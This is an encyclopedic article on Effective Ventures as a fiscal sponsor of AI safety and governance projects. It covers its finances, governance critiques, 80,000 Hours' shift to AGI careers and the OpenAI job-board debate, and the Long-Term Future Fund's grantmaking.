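# Effective Ventures as a host of AI safety and AI governance work

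## What Effective Ventures was and how a project lived inside it

Effective Ventures (EV) was the joint name of two charities, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) (EV UK) and Effective Ventures Foundation USA, Inc. (EV US). They employed the staff and held the money of many projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good with given resources. Some of these projects dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the technical work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, or with AI governance, which concerns the rules and institutions that steer AI. Each project had its own name, website and director and looked like a separate organisation to most outsiders, but it was legally part of EV UK, EV US or, in several cases, both.

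Effective Ventures listed among its projects the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the grantmaker EA Funds and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research and training centre. It also listed an online fellowship for teenagers and a group that encourages people to give to charity. AI was never the charity's stated purpose, and the AI projects shared a payroll and a board with work on global poverty and animal welfare.

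### Two Oxford groups and a shared charity

Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities, started in 2009. 80,000 Hours followed in early 2011. Both came out of Oxford and wanted a legal entity, so that year they jointly created the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The founders coined "effective altruism" while setting up the charity, and the movement later took its name from it. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered CEA on 20 November 2012.

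The new charity soon ran its own programmes: conferences, support for local groups, and an online discussion site, the EA Forum. People called this community work "CEA" as well, so the name now meant both the whole charity and one part of it. 80,000 Hours was part of the charity but not part of the community work.

The confusion grew as more projects joined. EV Ops, the team that handled payroll, accounts and legal matters, said when it took that name in 2022 that it had begun as two people at CEA. It then took on 80,000 Hours, EA Funds, Giving What We Can and the Forethought Foundation (a research group), and at the end of 2021 it separated from CEA the project. Next it took on GovAI, Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors) and the magazine Asterisk. The British charity also controlled its American sister from July 2021 to December 2022. EV UK's own income tripled from £18.6m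 in FY21 (the financial year that ended on 30 June 2021) to £55.7m in FY22.

The charity legally changed its name to Effective Ventures Foundation on 17 August 2022. It announced the change publicly on 13 September, the date given on the EA Forum's *Effective Ventures* page, and added "(UK)" to the name in February 2023. Since then, "Centre for Effective Altruism" has meant only the project that runs the conferences, the groups and the Forum.

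### What the host did for a project

The standard name for this arrangement is fiscal sponsorship. The EA Forum's *Fiscal sponsorship* page defines it as a non-profit offering its legal and tax-exempt status to a group whose work fits the non-profit's mission, usually under a contract and for a fee.

A project under EV had no legal existence apart from the charity. It could choose whom to hire, but the charity employed the staff and signed the leases and grant agreements. Anyone with a claim arising from the project's work had to bring it against the charity. This arrangement let new projects start quickly, because they could take tax-deductible donations and hire people without first registering a charity, finding trustees and building a finance department.

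According to the annual accounts that EV UK files with the Charity Commission as *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a donor who gave to 80,000 Hours was in fact giving to EV UK, on condition that it spend the money on 80,000 Hours. The charity recorded the gift in a restricted fund, which it may spend only on the donor's specified purpose. Each restricted fund has its own line in the accounts. The 80,000 Hours fund opened FY24 with £6.14m, took in £4.34m, spent £4.39m and closed at £6.08m after small transfers. Money given without conditions went into general funds, which the trustees could use as they saw fit.

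The charity recovered the cost of its central staff, lawyers and offices by charging projects according to their use of them. It recorded each charge as a reduction in the project's income, with a matching gain for the centre. A project's reported income is therefore a net figure and can understate what donors gave. In FY25, the fund of Non-trivial, the fellowship for teenagers, had a negative income of £44,582. Support costs across the charity were £6.2m in FY24, about 18% of all spending, but this included £1.7m of professional fees in a year when the charity was still dealing with the collapse of its donor FTX.

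The trustees, who are volunteers and elect their own successors, oversaw the projects. They had final legal responsibility for everything the charity did but left daily decisions to a chief executive and the project directors. For most of the charity's life, this division was a matter of custom. At Giving What We Can, one "active trustee" worked closely with the director on strategy, and Giving What We Can said the other projects had the same arrangement. In early 2023, EV UK adopted a formal Scheme of Delegation, which sets out the powers that pass from the board to the chief executive and to each project lead.

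### A grant returned without leaving the charity

For example, the FY24 accounts record that GovAI returned an unspent £166,235 that year from an earlier Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grant. The grant was to cover the cost of one employee for two years. EA Funds ran the LTFF, which makes mostly small grants for reducing catastrophic risks, above all from AI.

EV UK was both payer and payee, so its accounts record this as a transfer between funds. The GovAI fund fell by £166,235, the EA Funds grantmaking fund rose by the same amount, and the charity's total did not change. Between two independent charities, this would have been a repayment under a grant agreement. When Conjecture Ltd, an AI company outside the charity, returned £12,129 that it had not spent on a workshop, the same accounts recorded the sum as a negative grant because the money came from a separate legal entity.

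The GovAI entry shows that the charity, to its credit, kept track of what the money was for over several years and returned the remainder to the fund it came from. But GovAI and EA Funds were parts of the same charity, so neither could have sued the other if they had disagreed about who should keep the £166,235. The trustees, who were responsible for both, would have decided.

### The Future of Humanity Institute and Trajan House

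EV was linked with AI research before it hosted GovAI. EV UK kept a restricted fund to support the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), one of the first academic groups to study the dangers of advanced AI. The fund stood at £2.4m in July 2020. FHI belonged to the University of Oxford and was never a project of EV.

During FY21 EV UK moved £2.2m from that fund into its general funds, most likely because of building work. The charity spent £1.9m that year on fixed assets, nearly all of it on improving leased premises, and later wrote that FHI's move into Trajan House had cost more than expected. Trajan House, an office building on Mill Street in Oxford, is EV UK's registered address. FHI shared the building with the charity's staff and the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research centre.

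The two institutes' share of the rent and running costs pushed their funds into deficit. By June 2022 the FHI fund was £650,000 in deficit and the Global Priorities Institute fund £964,000. New grants covered both deficits in the following year. Until then, the charity had covered about £1.6m of spending with cash it held for other purposes, which was possible because restricted funds are tracked separately in the accounts but need not be kept in separate bank accounts. Both institutes have since closed. In FY25 a grant of about £9,000 supported desk space in the building for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative.

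### One large funder, with a seat on the board

Most of the projects raised their own money, often from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy was EV's biggest funder. EV UK reports this funding as related-party transactions because an Open Philanthropy employee was one of its trustees in each of these years.

| Year | EV UK's total income | From Open Philanthropy | Share | Open Philanthropy staff among the trustees |
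|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY23 | £62.0m | £39.0m | 63% | Claire Zabel |
| FY24 | £31.7m | £14.4m | 45% | Claire Zabel until March 2024, Eli Rose from February 2024 |
| FY25 | £12.1m | £7.1m | 59% | Eli Rose |

Open Philanthropy's share of income dipped in FY24 partly because that income included £8.4m that donors gave through Giving What We Can's donation platform for other charities. Without that money, the share was about 62%. EV UK wrote in its FY24 accounts that it depended on Open Philanthropy for a majority of its funding, and that it expected "ample warning" if the donor withdrew from a project.

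According to EV UK, Zabel and Rose both had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions on several of the charity's projects. By FY25, Rose was one of only three board members. In FY22, the chief executive of the FTX Foundation, which gave the charity £1.5m that year, was also a trustee.

It is debatable whether this is a fault. Large donors often take board seats at the charities they fund, and a grantmaker who knows a project well may help improve it. But a trustee's duty is to the charity, which may at some point need to resist its main funder or look for another. EV UK had ordinary safeguards, including a register of interests and a call for disclosures at the start of each board meeting. These make conflicts of interest visible but do not reduce the charity's dependence on its main funder.

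Tasha McCauley was a trustee of EV UK from 1 July 2021 to 14 March 2024. For more than two of those years, until November 2023, she was also a director of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. During that time she shared final responsibility for GovAI, which studied how to govern companies such as OpenAI, and for 80,000 Hours, which advised people on whether to work at them. Her two roles conflicted, even if she never took part in a decision affected by the conflict. Nothing in the charity's accounts suggests that she used either post to favour the other.

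### The criticism of the single board

In December 2022, a few weeks after FTX went bankrupt, a writer using the name Ludwig published *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* on the EA Forum. Ludwig had found it "very strange" to learn that 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, EA Funds and CEA were not independent of each other, and argued that the structure misled donors and exposed every project to the troubles of any one of them. The post noted that Giving What We Can recommended funds that belonged to the same charity. It described the LTFF's July 2021 award of $177,000 to GovAI as the charity paying itself, and pointed out that an introductory website on effective altruism linked to 80,000 Hours but not to a rival careers service, Probably Good. Ludwig proposed breaking up the charity.

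Commenters showed that parts of this were wrong, and Ludwig marked the errors in the text. Ludwig had first claimed that the founders built the structure to give the board central control over the movement's strategy, but later accepted that they built it to share operations and oversight. Ludwig had also missed a page where Giving What We Can disclosed its conflicts of interest, and a fund accused of secrecy had already promised to publish its grants. The GovAI example is also weaker than it looks, because GovAI joined the charity only in late 2021, some months after the date Ludwig gives for the grant. However, the returned £166,235 shows that GovAI's fund did hold LTFF money once both were part of the charity.

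The best evidence of how the arrangement felt comes from the replies of people who worked under it. A researcher at Giving What We Can wrote that the project set its own strategy, raised its own funds and did its own hiring, and relied on the charity mainly for finance, legal and personnel support. Its director, who had led it for two and a half years, could not recall the trustees ever having "exerted influence" over strategy. The director thought it fairer to complain that a few busy trustees had too many projects to give each one proper attention. Another commenter pointed out that Asterisk, hosted by the American charity, had published a very critical review of a book by William MacAskill, who was then a trustee of the British one.

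Much of the thread was about whether a project could have had the services without the legal merger. Peter Wildeford, who ran a similar hosting programme at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thought it could not. A project can hire outside accountants and lawyers, he argued, but under American law it must be part of a charity to share that charity's status. Others answered that outside firms can do nearly all the bookkeeping and payroll, and that an organisation with a budget in the millions saves little by sharing them, perhaps tens of thousands of dollars a year. On that view, hosting suits young or temporary projects, and the large ones had stayed too long. But leaving was difficult. Giving What We Can's director estimated that it would set the project back by one to two years of growth, because it would need new charities in two countries and would have to ask every regular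 donor to sign up again.

The two accounts were mostly compatible, since the staff described how the trustees behaved and Ludwig was worried about what they were able to do. "I did not expect them to use their power", Ludwig replied to the director, "but they clearly are able to". Events the next month gave his worry some support. On 30 January 2023 the trustee Owen Cotton-Barratt reported in *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* that the boards had become much more involved in daily operations since FTX's collapse, and had appointed an interim chief executive for each charity. Project leaders kept their jobs, but the charities now coordinated the legal, financial and communications strategies of all the projects far more than before, including projects that had never taken money from FTX.

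## AI career advice and online discussion: 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum

80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, gives free advice to people who want to do good through their careers. It was part of EV from the charity's founding, and the EA Forum developed within EV soon afterwards. Neither project does AI research. 80,000 Hours tries to persuade people that AI is dangerous and to help some of them find work on the problem, and much of the debate about how it does this took place on the Forum.

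### How AI reached the top of the list

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, according to its chief executive, Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*.

The ranking uses a framework common in effective altruism. Importance is the good that would come from solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more person adds. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more person can expect to do. A new researcher adds 1% to a field of a hundred people but only 0.001% to a field of a hundred thousand, so problems that few people work on score well. People consider personal fit later, when they choose a job. 80,000 Hours does not think that everyone who wants to do the most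 good should work on AI.

In a strategy published in May, 80,000 Hours (2026) argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction or leave humanity unable to shape its own future. Only a few thousand people worked on the problem, compared with millions on conventional social issues. 80,000 Hours thought the problem was tractable because laws and norms around AI were still forming. It also expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable mental work by 2040, and perhaps much sooner.

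This argument relies mostly on the estimate of AI's importance, which depends partly on ethics. 80,000 Hours counts the welfare of all future generations, so it considers extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. A reader who gives future people little weight would still have reason to worry about AI, but much less reason to prioritize it over a problem such as malaria.

### The narrower focus of 2025

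For nine years 80,000 Hours ranked AI as the top problem while still publishing advice about many others. On 20 March 2025 Bowerman announced that it would focus new effort on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Staff now thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought people could still influence how it arrived, before governments settled the rules, and that 80,000 Hours was well placed to help them.

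80,000 Hours would keep its old articles online but write almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AI. It would also set a higher standard for listing vacancies outside AI on its job board. Its advisers had to change less, because they already gave priority to people interested in AI.

A user called Rocky was excited about the new work but wanted it under a different name. Rocky argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a trusted site that could help people whatever problem they cared about, and that newer projects could not quickly replace it. Rocky added that if powerful AI was five years away, the world also needed its nuclear and pandemic specialists at their best, including those who doubted the forecast. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate site and might still build one. But it said it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website,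 and that the website did not convey how urgent it thought AI was.

That reply is convincing on honesty, since an adviser should not play down what it believes to be the main problem. It is less convincing on the gap Rocky described, because 80,000 Hours accepted that other fields would get less attention and could only point to other organisations, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

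Another user, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to its broader approach if AI investment fell below a set amount or if models missed a set benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said only that it would look for signs that the plan was failing. By May 2026 it still judged AI progress to be rapid, so nothing had yet tested its willingness to reverse course. Another critic complained that 80,000 Hours now treated the comparison of causes as finished. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that organisations have always needed some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

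In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* linked to guides on AI policy, technical safety research, security and hardware. The site's menu still listed older topics, including factory farming, global health and climate change, among its "core problems".

### What 80,000 Hours provides

The website explains problems and careers, and the podcast interviews experts. Advisers hold one-to-one calls with people who apply. The job board lists vacancies that staff think useful, either for their direct effect or for the skills they teach. Headhunters send hiring managers lists of candidates, and since 2025 a video team has made long documentaries about AI. 80,000 Hours (2025) published these figures in its review of the period from 2023 to mid-2025:

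| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Cost | $3.15m | $6.66m | $9.09m | $10.38m |
| Hours people spent on its content | not available | 445,955 | 531,374 | 578,733 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies listed | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,210 | 5,498 |
| Headhunting searches | not given | paused | 98 | 129 |

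A reader of the review divided cost by hours and got about $15 an hour in 2022 and $18 in 2024. These figures overstate the cost per hour because the costs include advising and the job board, whose hours aren't counted. Part of the rise probably reflects headhunting, which restarted in 2023 and adds cost but no hours.

By September 2025, the year's total hours were already more than double the 2024 figure, mostly because of video. One film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, had passed 10 million views by May 2026, according to Koehler. These viewers may be less committed than earlier audiences, and 80,000 Hours suspected the same of the audience its podcast was gaining on YouTube. Penguin Random House was due to publish a new edition of the 80,000 Hours career guide in May 2026, with two added chapters on AI.

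EV UK's accounts show spending on 80,000 Hours of £2.1m in FY21 and £5.2m in FY23. The FY22 figures are not comparable because they combine EV UK and EV US. 80,000 Hours' own totals are higher, most likely because some of its costs went through EV US.

80,000 Hours also lost its leader because it belonged to EV. Howie Lempel left after FTX collapsed to become interim chief executive of EV UK, and decided in October 2023 not to return. Bowerman took over 80,000 Hours in January 2024. The organisation said that the long interim had made it harder to form ambitious plans. Koehler later said that the changes of chief executive were among the reasons it had only 50 staff after fifteen years, as was its caution about hiring, which it now thinks was probably a mistake.

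### Counting changed careers

80,000 Hours has long judged itself by "plan changes". This is its term for major decisions, such as taking a job, starting a degree or switching to another problem, that people say they might not have made without 80,000 Hours. Staff had tracked 604 by the end of 2022 and guessed that the true number was nearer 2,000, because they hear of only a fraction. In 2024 80,000 Hours used a looser measure and reported that over 1,000 people had told it they had significantly changed their plans and expected to do more good as a result. By then it had advised over 4,000 people one-to-one.

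These numbers depend on people's own accounts of what they would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. People who are pleased with the advice are also more likely to report back. 80,000 Hours counts a plan change when someone moves towards work it favours, whether or not that work later achieves anything. It once estimated that an average plan change was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to the world, but outsiders cannot check this estimate because much of the underlying data contains personal details that 80,000 Hours will not publish.

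Surveys give some outside support. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else. Such a survey cannot reach people whom the advice put off. A 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy also placed 80,000 Hours among the most influential organisations for its respondents. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of 80,000 Hours, covering 80% of its general budget for the nine months to mid-2024. It therefore had good reason to find out whether its funding was effective, but it was not a disinterested judge.

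The headhunting figures are more informative because staff applied a stricter test. In its 2025 cases, 80,000 Hours counted a success when an organisation hired someone it was not already considering and who had not applied by another route. EV UK's accounts record 201 searches from January 2023 to June 2024. By September 2025 the total since the restart was 491, and 80,000 Hours knew of 24 hires in which a search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. More hires may have followed, since hiring takes time.

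The service has grown quickly since then. In August 2026 Lucia De Santis of 80,000 Hours reported that it had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter and had placed over 40 people since 2025. An AI system makes the first selection from a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a human headhunter refines it. About half of the people organisations eventually hired for these roles had never been in the database.

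80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reported that staff surveyed 91 organisations about the job board in late 2025 and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. It also sent more weak candidates than in 2024.

80,000 Hours publishes results that count against it. It spent $4.8m on paid marketing over two and a half years, then concluded that the advertisements were not attracting promising users cheaply enough, and cut the marketing budget from about $3m a year to $1m. But it warned that its 2025 review was more positive in tone than a fuller one would have been, and its *Organisational reviews* shows that it has since replaced in-depth reviews with shorter six-monthly updates. The evidence is good enough to believe that 80,000 Hours has moved hundreds of people into work it recommends, much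 of it on AI, but how far those people have reduced the danger is unknown.

### Jobs at OpenAI

That uncertainty matters most for jobs at AI companies, where a placement might do harm. In early 2024 a Forum user argued that even technical safety research at these companies did more harm than good, because it supported firms racing one another to build more powerful systems. 80,000 Hours disagreed and thought a job at a leading AI company could be the best step for some readers, even in a role outside safety.

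On 3 July 2024, Raemon (2024) made a narrower case in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. OpenAI had used its control over departing employees' shares to stop them criticising it. In Raemon's view, it had also broken a promise of computing power to its own safety team, and two waves of safety researchers had left. Raemon accepted that some people might still do good at OpenAI, but argued that they would need a clear plan and the nerve to resist pressure, and that a public job board could not select for either.

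The head of the job board replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. He said the board listed roles that let someone work on an important problem or gain the skills to do so, and that it did not endorse employers. The board had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work after the previous month's news. He argued that security jobs were worth filling even at a reckless company, because a stolen model would make matters worse.

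Raemon then asked how 80,000 Hours would notice if OpenAI called work "alignment" when it did little for safety. The head of the job board said he relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, and would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year. Raemon thought it made little sense to rely on descriptions written by a company with OpenAI's record.

Others defended the listings, arguing that OpenAI would fill the posts anyway, probably with people who cared less about safety. Raemon answered that the departures suggested that careful people could achieve little there. Another commenter doubted that anyone needed 80,000 Hours to tell them OpenAI was hiring. People qualified for a safety role at the best-known AI company would already know, so the listing could mainly sway undecided people, by lending the roles 80,000 Hours' good name. This is the hardest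 point to answer because it holds whatever OpenAI's motives are, though it applies less to security specialists, who might never have thought of applying.

80,000 Hours kept the listings but rewrote its warnings twice over the following weeks. Critics thought readers would still see the job board as an endorsement. One proposed separate sections for employers that 80,000 Hours supported and for jobs merely worth considering.

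The complaint has since widened to the whole movement. In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism's ties to AI companies left it unable to stop them, and that it was too willing to let AI systems take charge of the future. Six days later, in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) addressed people who could not change careers, arguing that the public could together have more influence than the AI companies and that the US government could easily stop the race to superintelligence if it made this its top priority. An organisation can advertise jobs at AI companies and also encourage voters to restrain those companies, but it has to explain more carefully which jobs it thinks help.

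### Two bodies in place of one

80,000 Hours left EV at the end of March 2025 and became two organisations. 80,000 Hours Limited, a non-profit company but not a registered charity, runs the website, podcast, job board and advising. 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, receives donations and owns the intellectual property.

80,000 Hours split its work between a charity and a company because of charity law. Some of its advice, for example to a person considering a job at a for-profit company, falls outside what it understands the Charity Commission to regard as clearly charitable. It would have had to limit that advice if it were only a charity, and would have lost much of the tax benefit on donations if it were only a company. Under the split, the charity pays only for clearly charitable work and the company can do the rest. This matters in practice for AI careers because many of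 the jobs in dispute are at for-profit companies. 80,000 Hours had advised on such jobs for years as part of a charity, and its explanation does not cover how EV dealt with the limit.

80,000 Hours expected the move to give it more legal, financial and reputational independence. A scandal elsewhere in EV can no longer create legal problems for 80,000 Hours, but people from the same small network still oversee it. 80,000 Hours named an Open Philanthropy employee among the company's directors and EV's general counsel among the charity's trustees. Anna Weldon, a former EV board member and the chief operating officer of CEA, sat on both boards. The company's board also included a deputy director at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

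### The EA Forum and its critics

CEA ran the Forum through its online team and was responsible for moderating it. In FY22 people spent 139,913 hours on the site, an average of about sixteen readers at any time. 80,000 Hours' website drew 119,649 hours in calendar 2022, a similar total if the two organisations counted hours in the same way. Activity on the Forum then fell for two years. It stabilised in FY25, according to EV UK's report in *Effective Ventures Foundation*. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that the Forum's annual fundraising event drew a record 113 posts at the end of 2025.

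CEA organised some of the Forum's AI discussions, including a 2023 debate on pausing AI development and a 2024 debate on the welfare of AI systems, and users started many others. The disputes over OpenAI's jobs and over the 2025 change of focus took place on the Forum, as did the attack on EV's single board. In each case, people criticised a charity, or one of its projects, on a site the charity owned.

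Few charities are as open to criticism as EV was here. It could have removed these posts but left them up. Readers' votes gave Raemon's post a score of 266, which is high for an attack on one of the charity's own projects. Staff replied at length under their own names, conceding some points and correcting others.

Public criticism also seems to have worked better than private complaint, though its effect was limited. The user who had objected to safety work at AI companies first emailed 80,000 Hours in 2023 and, by the user's account, got one job listing removed. A public post in early 2024 had the same result. Raemon's thread led 80,000 Hours to add new warnings to every OpenAI listing. But 80,000 Hours had already made the larger change of dropping most OpenAI jobs in response to news about the company. The Forum debate changed how it described the remaining jobs, but its staff still decided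 which jobs to list.

Forum users could not remove a trustee, inspect the private data behind the plan changes or make the staff answer them. Their influence depended on the staff caring what they thought, which the staff mostly did because the Forum's readers included many of their colleagues, donors and future recruits. Some critics may have kept quiet because they hoped for a job or a grant from the same circle.

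In early 2026 CEA and the Forum were still part of EV, though CEA aimed to become independent by the middle of the year. 80,000 Hours, by then a separate organisation, continued to use the Forum and advertised there for headhunters and podcast staff in August 2026.

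## The Long-Term Future Fund and its grants to AI researchers, 2017 to 2026

80,000 Hours could persuade people to work on AI safety, but those without an employer still needed money while they studied or tried out a research idea. Many of them applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). EA Funds ran the LTFF and three other funds, for global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism community. Each fund's managers decided who received the money that donors gave to it.

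CEA started EA Funds in 2017, when few other funders made grants for AI safety, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The LTFF's first manager, Nick Beckstead, also worked at Open Philanthropy. He said in a statement in CEA's *EA Funds* that he had meant to use the fund for grants he could not make through his employer. He found fewer of these than expected and stepped down.

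A group of managers took over the fund and invited anyone to apply. In early 2019, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led them to reopen a round that had already closed (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The managers voted separately, discussed the results and sent their recommendations to CEA, which checked them before paying the grants.

### From application to payment

Most managers had other jobs, often in AI safety, and worked three to ten hours a week for the fund. EA Funds wanted part-time managers because it trusted the judgement of people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they were funding. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) describes how the fund grew after she became chair in February 2021. She replaced three fixed application rounds a year with rolling applications, which brought in people whom other funders missed.

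One manager read each application closely, often interviewed the applicant or consulted an expert, and wrote an assessment with a score. Other managers could then add their own scores. The LTFF's managers also ran a sister fund for AI, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, whose *Our grantmaking process* gives a scale from −5 to +5, with approval at an average of about 2.5 to 3. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 average 2.67, which is enough to pass if the threshold is 2.5.

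The LTFF's managers wanted one enthusiastic manager to be able to get a grant approved despite others' doubts. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $99,330 grant to maintain websites for newcomers to AI safety. The manager who investigated it was strongly in favour, two others doubted that it was good enough, and it passed a vote. The managers reasoned that a few great successes make up for many failures, and that one person's excitement is a better guide to those successes than general agreement. By 2023, however, there was often no real vote. Bergal wrote that a single manager evaluated most applications and that she provided the second opinion.

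Under EA Funds' conflict-of-interest policy, managers had to disclose any relationship that might bias them and normally had to stay out of the discussion and the vote. They could not propose a grant to an organisation that had employed them in the previous year. According to one manager, a manager would always withdraw over a romantic relationship, very likely over shared work or housing, and probably over a close friendship. For weaker ties, managers would usually only disclose them.

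The managers' decision was legally a recommendation. EV held the money in restricted funds, checked that each grant complied with charity law, and paid it. At the request of EV's lawyers, the fund's report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) included three appendices on who was eligible, how managers set stipends, and why paying someone to study AI alignment served a charitable purpose. Managers commonly offered about 70% of what they thought the person would earn in industry. They wanted to keep good researchers from leaving for AI companies without attracting people who were only after the money.

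### What the money paid for

From 2017 to 2026 the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35m, according to EA Funds. That is an average of about $43,000. Bergal's account and the two payout reports give figures for three periods:

| Period | Grants | Total | Average grant | Share of applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | about $1.3m | $38,000 | 16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16m | $37,000 | 37% |
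| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36m | $38,000 | 19% |

A few large grants raise the average. Among the 16 grants dated April 2023 on the fund's public list, the median was about $14,000. Fourteen of the 16 concerned AI and accounted for 85% of the money. One month is a small sample, but it fits EA Funds' statement that the LTFF had become "mostly focused on AI risk".

The LTFF's payments fell by about a third, from roughly $760,000 a month up to April 2023 to $490,000 a month over the next eleven months. EV UK's accounts are a poor guide to the LTFF's later grants because they combine all four EA Funds and leave out anything EV US paid. According to *Effective Ventures Foundation*, the four funds' combined grantmaking in those accounts fell from £4.6m in FY24 to £2.6m in FY25.

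The smallest grant that the fund's managers highlighted in 2024 was $1,500 to Joshua Clymer, who was starting his first technical project in AI safety. He used it to rent processors and test whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. The models did not do so reliably, even when they probably had the information to answer correctly. Clymer and his co-authors published a paper on the results and a benchmark.

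Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic later published similar work. Linchuan Zhang, the manager who wrote up the grant, considered both projects among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft of the write-up objected that Anthropic's results were far more valuable, because only Anthropic's were strong enough to justify further work by others. Zhang found this plausible but lacked the technical knowledge to settle it.

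The fund supported Alexander Turner repeatedly from 2020, including $115,411 for his team and $220,000 for a year of his own research in 2023. The team studied how to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the $220,000 grant, had long thought Turner's research directions unpromising, but considered the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka wanted to reward work that proved a sceptic partly wrong.

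Other grants paid for training and publicity. SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, received $316,000 in June 2022. By September 2023, many applications from participants seeking money to continue their research had added to the LTFF's shortage of funds. The managers thought these applications were better than usual.

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, received $121,575 for another year. The LTFF had been his first significant funder. His videos typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views. He had gone about a year without releasing one, then published a long video that the managers admired. They thought his other projects, including a large question-and-answer website, had achieved less.

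### Where the line fell

In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, after changing details to hide the applicants' identities. Seven concerned AI and two biosecurity. The smallest was $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable computer code. The largest was $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. Others included $60,000 to study deception in language models for six months and $25,000 for a legal scholar to finish a book on AI governance.

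Most of these applicants already had publications or had built an organisation. The fund was turning away people with real records, although the list does not separate accepted applications from rejected ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had explained in 2023, in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, that the threshold for funding depended on the money available. If they had only $100,000 for six months, they might spend $40,000 to keep a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution.

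The fund's managers raised their standard for grants at the end of 2022, when FTX's collapse reduced the money available. Under the new standard, they would have rejected 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. The standard was highest around September 2023 and had eased by the following spring. The managers also became stricter about research into the inner workings of AI models, partly because their own grantees' success had attracted other funders to the subject.

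### Slow answers and thin evidence

Applicants complained most about the waiting. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but the average over the fund's life was 54 days because some people waited far longer. In EA Forum comments on the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) report, one applicant said they had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and a manager apologised. By then the fund had put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its standard, and not every applicant knew.

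In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a discussion hosted by Zhang (2023), a critic said that a fund unable to answer on time should perhaps not be the alternative to Open Philanthropy that the field needed. Zhang called the criticism "very fair" and hoped a new chair would make speed a priority. Another manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. Bergal accepted much of the blame because she had opened applications year-round without creating a team that could handle them.

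A former manager thought the lack of time also affected who got money. In their view, busy managers relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew had a much better chance. The former manager had left to deal with work on an EV board after FTX's collapse, and stayed away because of doubts about a fund that moved money "primarily within existing social circles". Their proposed remedy was to hire managers with more time and less expertise. Bergal replied that weaker evaluators had made more work for her, because she could not trust their summaries and had to read the applications herself. Both points are persuasive, and together they suggest that the fund needed full-time experts, whom it had found very hard to recruit.

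The fund also published less about its grants as it grew. Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were overwhelmed, and put short entries in a database instead. She accepted that outsiders would learn less but preferred to spend the time making more grants. She also let grantees ask for no public record, and 52 did so between January 2022 and April 2023, for grants worth $1.41m. Zhang later grew more sceptical of anonymous grants, suspecting that some people asked for privacy only because publicity was a nuisance. The report for the eleven months to March 2024 appears to be the last of its kind.

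The managers write frankly in the published reports, but the reports do not measure impact well, since the managers picked the examples and mostly judged the results themselves. They funded Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research on alignment largely on references, because Habryka had engaged little with its central ideas and knew nobody else who could explain them simply. Zhang felt "really good" about a $200,000 grant to the forecasting website Manifold Markets, but grew less sure of its value as money became scarcer.

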